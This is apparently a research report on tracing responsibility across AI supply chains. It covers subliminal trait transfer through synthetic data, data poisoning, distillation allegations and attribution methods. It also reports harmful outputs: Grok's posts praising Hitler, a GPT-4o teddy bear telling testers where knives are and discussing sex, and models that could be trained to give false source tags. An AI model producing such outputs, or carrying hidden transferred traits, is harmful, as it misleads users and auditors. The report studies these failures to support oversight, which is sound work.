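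Their account also predicts which preferences will fail to transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the original Qwen model did not make it favour those animals, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either. Blank and colleagues also found that a vector from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from Qwen. This fits the weak transfer between unrelated models, since the same preference corresponds to a different direction in each.

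Other researchers have looked for the signal in the numbers. One group proposed that some numbers are entangled with particular animals, so that making a model more likely to produce the number also makes it more likely to name the animal. Another group found that the effect persisted without the entangled numbers and depended on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different digits.

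To remove the effect of order, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences, then filled new sequences with random draws at those frequencies. The new sequences retained 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. At least for Pythia, this is also evidence against Hickok's suspicion, because it is hard to see how randomly drawn numbers could contain a meaningful reference to an elephant. But earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. An auditor therefore cannot rely on number counts to reveal a trait, since the signal may lie in the order.

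### Where the effect disappears

Several models and traits did not behave as the original study would suggest. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral 8B. In Qwen, students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. Replacing the numbers with chess moves generally weakened the effect.

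The system prompt can strongly affect whether an inherited trait appears. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of replies when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. An auditor could therefore pass a model that behaves quite differently once a customer changes its system prompt.

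The title of that study refers to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, so they concluded it was a by-product of LoRA. That conclusion now looks too strong, because *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, and Tang and colleagues produced it while training every parameter of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Nief and colleagues' finding that the effect is fragile has held up better.

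### What an auditor needs to know about synthetic data

Suppose company C, which fine-tunes company B's base model for the medicines app, buys 10,000 synthetic appointment schedules to teach its model to book pharmacy visits. The supplier generated them with its own copy of B's model, which it had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The schedules contain only dates and times and are properly licensed. C could read every line and find nothing wrong, yet its model might become more likely to give bad advice because both models have the same base.

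To notice the risk, an auditor would need to know which model generated the schedules, what base model it came from, and how the supplier had fine-tuned and prompted it. The model's name would not be enough, because in the Trump experiment the biased teacher and the ordinary one were the same model with different system prompts.

Public records rarely give this much detail. For example, OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra did not name the internal models that generated some of the model's synthetic data. A developer's internal models can include other versions of the model it is training, and these are the teachers most likely to share a base model with the student.

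Testing the teacher would help, but a mild preference in the teacher does not guarantee weak transfer. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on documents that contained statements of a preference. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the start, the teachers' measured preference hardly changed, but students trained on the teachers' probabilities picked up much less of it.

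*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method for looking for transferred traits without specifying them in advance. Its developers tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B. The method also relies on the teacher showing the trait consistently across tasks, so it might miss a trait that depends on a hidden trigger.

A small share of bad data may also be unsafe, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small number of corrupted documents can affect even a large model.

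### Anthropic's allegations against three Chinese companies

A developer that uses synthetic data without permission has little reason to record its source. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the campaigns broke its terms of service.

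| Company | Exchanges alleged | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

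Anthropic also cited internet addresses and, in some cases, partner companies that had seen the same activity on their own platforms. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Most of this evidence concerns who sent the requests. Anthropic inferred their purpose from the many accounts sending very similar prompts about a few valuable skills, such as coding. This inference is reasonable, but the company did not publish its logs or a comparison of the resulting models, so outsiders cannot check which model, if any, learned from Claude. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

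None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. American officials took up the issue in July, when Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, and the Chinese government then replied (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, was produced by distillation (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

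China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations of distillation "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied the distillation and also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. If the practice is that common, the allegation is more plausible, though this does not prove it.

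In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The ministry called these accusations groundless too, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

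In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from Kimi customers to Claude over ten days, shown the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. If so, the provenance problem affected the product as well as the training data, because customers who chose Kimi were receiving answers from a different company's model.

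### What a product built on Kimi could inherit

If Anthropic is right, a product built on Kimi may inherit traits from Claude, which Anthropic never licensed for that purpose. Cursor's Composer 2 is the obvious example, but whether it could have inherited such traits depends on which Kimi models were trained on Claude's outputs. In February, Anthropic did not say whether Moonshot had used the exchanges to train Kimi K2.5, the version Cursor built on. Most of the Moonshot activity that Anthropic alleged in September dates from May to July 2026, after Composer 2 came out in March.

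None of the subliminal learning experiments used Claude as the teacher or Kimi as the student, so they do not show that any trait passed from Claude to Kimi. Hidden transfer is also less likely because the two models have different bases. Tang and colleagues found only small effects between Pythia and OLMo, and a preference that passes easily between two copies of Claude may have no effect on Kimi. Transfer is still possible, though. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering, and the exchanges that Anthropic describes were mostly ordinary text and code.

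Kimi could also have picked up traits from Claude without any hidden signal. If Claude's code often stored passwords insecurely, a model trained on that code could learn the same mistake from the visible text, whatever base model it started from. Composer 2 could then inherit the fault from Kimi, unless Cursor's training corrected it.

Anthropic would be an unusual upstream supplier in that case. It says it tried to block the accounts, and it could hardly have tested Kimi or warned Cursor about a use it had not approved. It also says Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it. Moonshot would know what it had trained Kimi on and would be much better placed to tell Cursor.

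Without Moonshot's records, investigators would have to identify the teacher from the models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that compares a model with an earlier version of itself and looks for the influence of possible teachers. The method identified the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy, though only in a simplified setting with one teacher and one stage of distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only text from the current student and the candidate teachers, so outsiders could try it on a closed model such as Composer 2.

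Neither kind of test would be straightforward here. Developers have distilled so many models from one another that Kimi might have picked up a resemblance to Claude through a third model. An investigator should test a downloaded copy of Kimi rather than Moonshot's own service. If Anthropic's September allegation is true, some of that service's replies came from Claude, and for those replies the test would compare Claude with itself.

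## The Accountability Attribution Score: measuring what each training stage contributed

An investigator with a developer's training records could ask how much each stage of training contributed to a particular reply, rather than having to infer the model's sources from its replies. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Accountability Attribution Score to estimate this. Despite its name, the score measures each stage's causal contribution rather than its accountability.

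### What the score measures

The score estimates the difference between the finished model and the model that would exist if one stage had not happened:

τ = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The input, such as a user's question |
| K | The end of training, after the last step |
| S | The stage under investigation, which is a set of training steps |
| θ_K | The finished model's parameters |
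| θ_K(0_S) | The parameters the model would have ended with if the developer had skipped the steps in S and carried out all the others |
| γ | A number measuring the behaviour, such as the logarithm of an answer's probability |
| τ | The stage's effect on that number |

Suppose the model in the medicines app gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.6, and would have given it 0.2 if company C had not fine-tuned it. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −1.61, so τ is 1.10. The positive sign means that C's fine-tuning made the reply more likely.

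The formula compares the stage with skipping it, not with doing it more carefully. Without company B's pretraining, C would be fine-tuning a network of random numbers, which could hardly write a sentence. B's stage would therefore get a high score for the harmful reply, but also for almost any other fluent reply, so an investigator would learn little from the score about whether B had cleaned its data badly. Because a stage can be any set of steps, the investigator can instead score only those in which B trained on company A's forum posts.

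### How the estimate avoids retraining

Measuring a stage's contribution by training without it requires rerunning every later stage. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by tracking each training step's effect through the later steps.

Immediately after a step, its effect is simply the change it made to the parameters. Every later step then enlarges or shrinks that difference, because how far a step moves the parameters depends on where they start. The researchers estimate this from the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and the Hessian, the table of the loss's curvature that influence functions also use. In its simplest form, the rule is:

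effect after step k = (1 − η_k H_k) × effect before step k

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k and H_k is the Hessian. The full version also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each step's movement into the next, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. After the last step, the researchers multiply what remains of the effect by the gradient of γ, which converts a change in the parameters into a change in behaviour. A stage's score is the sum of its steps' effects. The calculation up to the last step does not depend on what the model is asked, so an investigator could do it once and reuse it for thousands of replies.

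The Accountability Attribution Score follows a single training run, whereas most influence methods describe the average model that a dataset would produce. The score therefore depends on training settings as well as data. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through training, the scores of the later steps fell. A provenance record that listed only datasets would not capture this effect.

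### Two stages whose effects cancel out

Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Stage 1 moves it halfway towards 4, to 2. Stage 2 then moves it halfway towards 0, to 1. The behaviour γ is the parameter's value.

- **Without stage 1**, stage 2 would start at 0, which is already its target, and stay there. The effect of stage 1 is 1 − 0 = +1.
- **Without stage 2**, the parameter would stay at 2. The effect of stage 2 is 1 − 2 = −1.

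The estimate gives the same result. If the loss is half the squared distance from the target, the curvature is 1 and a half-step corresponds to a learning rate of ½. Stage 1 changes the parameter by 2, and stage 2 multiplies that change by 1 − ½ × 1 = ½, leaving an effect of 1.

The two effects add up to 0, although training moved the parameter by 1. Each is the correct answer to a separate question, but they are not shares of the movement, so nobody could use them to divide the blame for it.

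The estimate can be wrong when a stage contains more than one step. In the same example, if an investigator treated both steps as one stage, adding their effects would give a score of 0. But skipping both would leave the parameter at 0 instead of 1, so the true effect is +1. Steps in real training are much smaller, but a stage can contain many thousands of them, and the errors may accumulate.

### Making the shares add up

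The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The rule considers every order in which the contributors could join, records how much each one changes the result on joining, and takes the average. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

ψ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [U(T with i) − U(T)]

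ψ_i is contributor i's share, n is the number of contributors, T is any group that leaves out i, |T| is the group's size, and U is the result a group produces. In the example, U is 0 with no stages, 2 with stage 1 alone, 0 with stage 2 alone and 1 with both. Each group has a weight of ½, so the shares are:

- Stage 1: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1.5
- Stage 2: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 2) = −0.5

These shares add up to 1, the distance the parameter moved. But half of each share comes from an order in which stage 2 joins first, which for a real model would mean fine-tuning without a base model. Lee and colleagues discuss versions of the rule that leave out such orders. In the example, only one order then remains, and the shares change again.

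| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip one stage at a time | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, both orders | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value, stage 1 always first | +2 | −1 | 1 |

The choice of orders could greatly change the shares assigned to companies C and D. Suppose again that the harmful reply needed both C's fine-tuning and D's system prompt. The ordinary Shapley value gives each company half. If the investigator decides that a prompt can only come after fine-tuning, the harmful reply always appears when D joins, so D gets the whole amount. In general, when a result needs every member of a group, the restricted versions give a share only to members that no other member must come after.

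The shares also depend on what counts as one contributor. If C had fine-tuned in two rounds and the reply needed both, the ordinary rule would give a third to each round and a third to D. D's share would fall from a half to a third because of how C organised its work.

Lee and colleagues' method lets users weight contributors, for instance by how much they trust them, which makes some orders count more than others. They recommend varying the weights to see whose share is unstable. In the two-stage example, with both orders allowed, stage 1's share could be anywhere between 1 and 2 depending on the weights, so reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 1.5.

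There is a good argument for the ordinary rule, the Shapley value. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a known theorem that only this rule meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who make the same difference get the same share, and each share depends only on the differences a contributor makes and never falls when those differences grow. But the paper also shows that the Shapley value can assign a participant more blame after it improves its own conduct. Measuring each participant's blame by leaving out only that participant avoids this problem, but the shares can add up to more than the total blame. The paper studies agents making decisions together, not training stages, though a company that paid damages according to Shapley values might face the same disincentive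 to improve.

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the same 2026 conference as the score, argues that deciding who must compensate the victim is also separate from deciding who is to blame, and requires different information. Courts have their own rules for dividing liability.

### Agreement with retraining

Zhang and colleagues first planted influences in the training data of a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. They trained it on 100 images, and the only 4 was inserted at step 30. That step had the highest score for recognising the inserted image. It also helped the network recognise other 4s but slightly hurt its recognition of 9s, which look similar. In another run, they gave 500 of 10,000 images the wrong labels, and the steps that used those images got negative scores.

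They then looked for faults they had not planted. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender, so a model that learns to recognise blonde hair may also learn to recognise gender. The researchers divided one training run into ten parts and scored each for its effect on predicting gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring parts lowered the log-probability of the correct gender by 0.113 (a fall of about 11 per cent in the probability), while retraining without the lowest-scoring part raised the log-probability by 0.086. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 to detect toxic comments and scored its tendency to pick up on religious terms. These opposite effects are good evidence for the scores, because removing any part shortens the training, and shorter training alone would not explain both a rise and a fall.

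Finally, the researchers trained models in three stages on different data, then retrained them with each stage left out to measure its true effect. They compared these effects with the estimates across a set of test examples. A correlation of 1 means the patterns of the true and estimated effects match perfectly.

| Task and model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair in photographs (ResNet-18) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
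| Toxic comments (Gemma 3) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays (DenseNet-121) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The X-ray test most closely resembles a supply chain because its three stages used images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The score beat an adapted older method in eight of these nine comparisons.

Each of these correlations covers a single stage, so it shows whether the estimates identify which examples that stage affected most, but not whether the estimated effects are the right size. An estimate that halved every effect would still have a correlation of 1. This matters because dividing responsibility depends on comparing the stages. If the estimates were half the true size for stage 1 and accurate for stage 2, both columns could show very high correlations even though the comparison between stages was badly wrong.

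Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows with the square of the changes a stage made and exponentially with the number of steps from the stage's start to the end of training. The limit therefore allows very large errors for stages that come early or change the model a lot. Pretraining is the hardest case because it comes first and changes the model most. The photograph results fit this pattern, since the estimates improved with each stage, but the X-ray results do not, since the estimates were worst for the last stage.

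### Cost and failures

The method requires a developer to save gradients and other details at every training step. Saving them slowed training a great deal for small image models but only slightly for language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives times in seconds for 8,000 training examples on one graphics processor.

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with records | Calculating the scores |
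|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 824 | 2,903 | 820 |
| ResNet-34 | 907 | 5,538 | 1,610 |
| Pythia-410M with LoRA | 979 | 1,049 | 1,497 |

The language model in this table has 410 million parameters, of which the researchers trained only 788,000. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, is about 2,500 times larger. Investigators can keep the calculation manageable by treating each layer of a model separately, but this loses some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method can work for foundation models. Their formulas also assume a basic training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers usually train large language models with other algorithms, such as Adam.

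The method had difficulty with a deliberate attack, in which the researchers added images containing a pattern that teaches a model to give the label an attacker has chosen. The scores clearly identified the poisoned batches (groups of examples that a model processes in one step) when the researchers put these images in separate batches, but could not distinguish poisoned batches from clean ones when they spread the images across every batch. Forum posts from company A would present the same problem, because developers usually mix many sources in each batch of pretraining data. Influence functions, which score single examples, suit that case better.

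Zhang and colleagues warn against using the scores as proof of individual fault, because a stage can reflect choices that other people made about data, labels and infrastructure. They also warn that a developer could publish only the results that favour it.

### Searching the training text with OLMoTrace

A simpler approach is to search the training data for a reply's wording. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, can do this because it publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a reply with 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

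The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages in the reply that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps those with the least common wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the whole exchange. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool showed web pages containing the same words, so a user could check whether the pages were reliable.

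Liu and colleagues state that a match does not mean the document caused the reply. The absence of a match also proves little. In the subliminal learning experiments, number sequences gave a model a preference for owls, though searching them for the word "owl" would have found nothing.

The search can also miss the source when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers renamed items such as variables in copied code. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it was 30 to 45 percentage points worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

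### Training a model to name its sources

DebugLM, a method from researchers in California, builds a record of data sources into the model. During training, the model sees each example twice: once normally, and once with a special marker before the question and, after the answer, a tag naming the example's dataset. A developer can later put the marker before any question, and the model will add a dataset tag to its reply.

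In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each on five datasets, four in a first stage and one in a second. On new questions, the models named the right dataset about 96 per cent of the time. With a second kind of instruction, they refused almost every question related to a chosen dataset while still answering the others. If B discovered that A's forum posts were dangerous, it could use this second instruction to block the affected answers before it had time to retrain.

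But the tags are weak evidence of cause. Mo and colleagues counted a tag as correct if it named the dataset that the test question came from. They did not test whether removing that dataset changed the answer. A separate one-billion-parameter model, trained only to sort text by dataset, did slightly better, at about 98 per cent. The datasets covered subjects as different as invented authors and medical questions, so naming the right one may require little more than recognising the subject. If B's pretraining data and C's conversations both covered medicines, a tag for C's conversations would not rule out an effect from B's pretraining.

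Developers also cannot add DebugLM to a finished model without further training, and someone could train a model to give false tags. For example, C could train its version to tag every medical answer as coming from B's data.

### Who could run each method

The table shows how the methods apply to the medicines example if B and C have each kept records of their own training and C has its own copy of B's model.

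| Method | What it shows | What it requires | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability Attribution Score | Estimated effect of leaving out a stage | Records of that stage and every later one | C for its own stage; B and C together for B's |
| Shapley value | A division of the total effect | The result for every combination of stages | B and C together |
| OLMoTrace | Wording that a reply shares with training text | A searchable copy of the text | B for pretraining; C for fine-tuning |
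| DebugLM | The source that a model has learned to name | Tags added during training | B or C, each for its own data |

D could not run any of them. D's system prompt is not a training step, so the score does not cover it. It is easy to test the effect of the prompt or C's whole fine-tuning stage by removing it, so the score is most useful for the earlier stages. However, the score is least reliable for those stages, and their records belong to another company. Computing the Shapley value quickly becomes impractical as stages are added, because ten stages would give 1,024 combinations to train or estimate.

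B and C might be able to calculate an early stage's score without exchanging their data. B could calculate how its training on A's posts had changed the model's parameters by the end of pretraining, and send C the result as one number per parameter. C could then carry that effect through its own training steps. Nobody appears to have tried this, and C would have to trust B's numbers because it could not check them without B's data.

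Open models avoid much of this difficulty. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two outside researchers used influence functions to estimate which kinds of training documents had shaped a model's social reasoning. They did not need a supplier's permission because Ai2 had already published the data. The Accountability Attribution Score would also need step-by-step records, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that investigators without them might approximate the missing steps from saved versions of the model.

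### How explanations lose accuracy along a chain

If companies will not share their records, each could explain its own part and pass that explanation down the chain. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the explanations' accuracy. Their example is a hiring tool that depends on other companies' models, such as one that extracts text from CVs. The explanations are linear, meaning they show how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. The company at the end of the chain multiplies its suppliers' explanations by its own to explain the final decision.

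Errors also multiply along the chain. Suppose one model's output rises by 2 for each unit of input, and the next model's by 3, so the true combined effect is 6. If both companies overstate their figures by 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21 per cent too high. With five such companies, it would be 61 per cent too high. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

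They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing explanations assembled from each company's part with explanations from someone who could examine the whole system. The two diverged more as the chains grew longer and as each model relied on more suppliers. The assembled explanations were also less useful, because an applicant who followed one would have to change more about herself to reverse a rejection.

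These models pass results to one another while the product is running, whereas B's and C's training stages produce a single model, so the theorem does not apply directly to the Accountability Attribution Score. The researchers argue, however, that any information passed along a chain needs careful handling. They conclude that where laws require explanations, policymakers must either limit the chain's length and width or require greater accuracy from suppliers as it grows. A company could also query its suppliers' models directly, but each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and the supplier may charge for each query.

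## An AI toy and Grok: behaviour set by the product around the model

Two failures in 2025 raised the question of whether the model or the product built around it was at fault. Kumma, an OpenAI-powered teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy, talked about sex and told testers where to find knives. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler on the social network X after xAI changed its instructions. FoloToy and OpenAI could each blame the other, but xAI had made both the model and the product.

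### What testers heard from the teddy bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, and managed to test three (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One of the toys, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model through a website.

When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told testers where people usually keep knives, pills and matches, sometimes also advising them to ask an adult. When running on Mistral Large, a French company's model, it explained how to light a match. When testers brought up sex or drugs early in a conversation, Kumma tended to give a little information and change the subject. In GPT-4o conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices at length and introduced some that the tester had not mentioned.

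The testers were adults who brought up words that a small child probably would not use. The toys also answered the same question differently at different times. The results are therefore good evidence of what Kumma could say, but not of how often children heard it.

The other two toys, a robot called Miko 3 and Curio's stuffed rocket, also called Grok but unrelated to xAI's chatbot, refused more often. Their makers' safeguards may explain the difference. Miko 3, for instance, usually remembered nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation was less likely to wander off topic. But the toys may also have run on different models. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but Murray and colleagues could not find out exactly which models either toy used.

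### How OpenAI and FoloToy responded

When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys built on its models, the company referred to its usage policies, which require businesses that deploy the models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said that it monitors activity on its services and offers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not tell whether toy makers had to use them. The policies left FoloToy to make the model safe for children under 13, whom OpenAI does not allow to use ChatGPT.

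PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), and FoloToy stopped selling Kumma. By 25 November, FoloToy was selling its toys again, after "a full week of rigorous review" (Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*).

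FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety rules. In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained matches or sexual kinks (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The new rules may have caused this, but FoloToy may also have changed the model. Landymore found GPT-5.1 among the options in the customer portal (*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). Gizmodo reported that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", while Must Share News reported that the site named Coze, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance.

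In 2026, FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy might have been making a false claim, or it might have opened a new account under another name. PIRG found that accounts were easy to open. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's testers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

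OpenAI's policy gives toy makers a clear duty, but OpenAI did not ask new customers whether they made toys. The company said that it acts against developers who break its rules and runs software to detect harm to minors. In lawsuits against Character.AI and Google, courts have begun to consider the separate question of whether a supplier is liable to an injured user.

### xAI's explanation of Grok's posts

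On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). "Upstream" here refers to xAI's own software, not another company. The update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and was active for 16 hours.

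The update gave Grok instructions to "tell it like it is", not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering (Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). xAI removed the code and said it would publish the new system prompt on GitHub.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". If the model stayed the same while the behaviour changed, the instructions did make a difference. It does not follow that the model made none. The instructions that xAI quoted do not mention Hitler, so Grok's words about him must have drawn on its training or on the posts whose tone it was told to reflect. Elon Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe a weakness in the model as well as in its instructions. xAI also had a commercial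 reason to blame the instructions, since it can replace them overnight, whereas a fault in the model could affect every product built on it.

Outsiders could read the published prompt, compare it with later versions and try it on other models, but they could not confirm that xAI was using exactly that text or see anything that other code added to it. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked xAI whether tests before Grok's updates of 14 May and 4 July had given any warning. The July update came three days before the faulty instructions took effect, and outsiders could not rule out that it had contributed.

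A later incident shows why fixing a fault does not establish what caused it. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI fixed this by changing the prompts, but the fault also depended on the model searching the web, the search tool, and what people had written online about the first incident.

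### Swapping the instructions and the model

A swap test can separate the effect of the wrapper from that of the model. The investigator keeps the model and replaces the instructions, then restores the original instructions and replaces the model. Replacing both gives a baseline. The table shows the expected results for three possible causes.

| What the investigator runs | Instructions at fault | Model at fault | Only the combination fails |
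|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, original model | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| New instructions, original model | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Original instructions, new model | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New instructions, new model | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Because a model's replies vary, the investigator has to repeat each run many times and compare rates. Suppose a toy gives harmful replies in 30 per cent of conversations, but in only 2 per cent with new instructions, 3 per cent with a new model and 1 per cent with both. Compared with that 1 per cent, the original model alone adds 1 percentage point and the original instructions alone add 2. If their effects simply added up, the original toy would give harmful replies in 4 per cent of conversations. The other 26 points appear only when the original model and instructions are used together, which statisticians call an interaction.

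In that case, the toy maker can truthfully say that its instructions are nearly safe with another model, and the model's supplier can say the same about its model with other instructions. Both contributed to the harm, and either could have prevented most of it.

The result also depends on which instructions replace the originals. Any model might look safe with instructions written by a child-safety specialist, and the original instructions might look good compared with none. A fair test of FoloToy's conduct would use instructions that a reasonably careful toy maker would have written.

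A product with more parts needs more test runs. Five parts, each with an original and a replacement, can be combined in 32 ways. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a workplace chatbot whose user writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his messages about late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and the chatbot's model writes a response. A passing complaint ends in a formal report, although no part has obviously malfunctioned. Tests of the finished product could reveal this outcome, which tests of the model alone would miss, but they would not explain it.

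PIRG's tests of Kumma allow a partial comparison of two models in the same toy. The bear gave out unsafe information with both GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which suggests weak safeguards in the toy, though PIRG did not report the same questions for both models. PIRG reported the long sexual conversations only with GPT-4o. The model may have contributed more to those, since OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. xAI described only a change to Grok's instructions, so its account does not show how another model would have behaved under the same instructions.

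### The records a swap test needs

To reproduce a failure, an investigator needs the exact version of every part in use at the time. The table shows who would normally hold each record.

| Record | Kumma | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | FoloToy and the model's supplier | xAI |
| Full instructions sent to the model | FoloToy; the supplier, if it keeps requests | xAI; the public for published prompts |
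| The conversation up to the failure | FoloToy; the supplier, if it keeps requests | xAI; the public for posts on X |
| Filter decisions and search results | Whichever company runs the filter or search | xAI |
| Dated list of changes | Each company for its own part | xAI |

The record has to include the whole conversation because Kumma's worst replies came late in long exchanges. For a toy, this means storing what a child said, which carries a privacy risk. A transcript would usually be enough for the test, so the company could delete the voice recording.

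Even the supplier's records may not show which products use its model. Alilo, a Chinese company, advertises a toy rabbit as running on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from Alilo's domain. Alilo could have been reaching the model through an intermediary, or its advertising could have been wrong.

The investigator also needs the old model to be available. Even if FoloToy kept perfect records of its instructions, only OpenAI could run the version of GPT-4o that answered the testers. xAI controls everything needed to reproduce its failure, so a regulator would need to deal with only one company, but no other company has records that could be used to check xAI's account.

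### How often incident records identify a supplier

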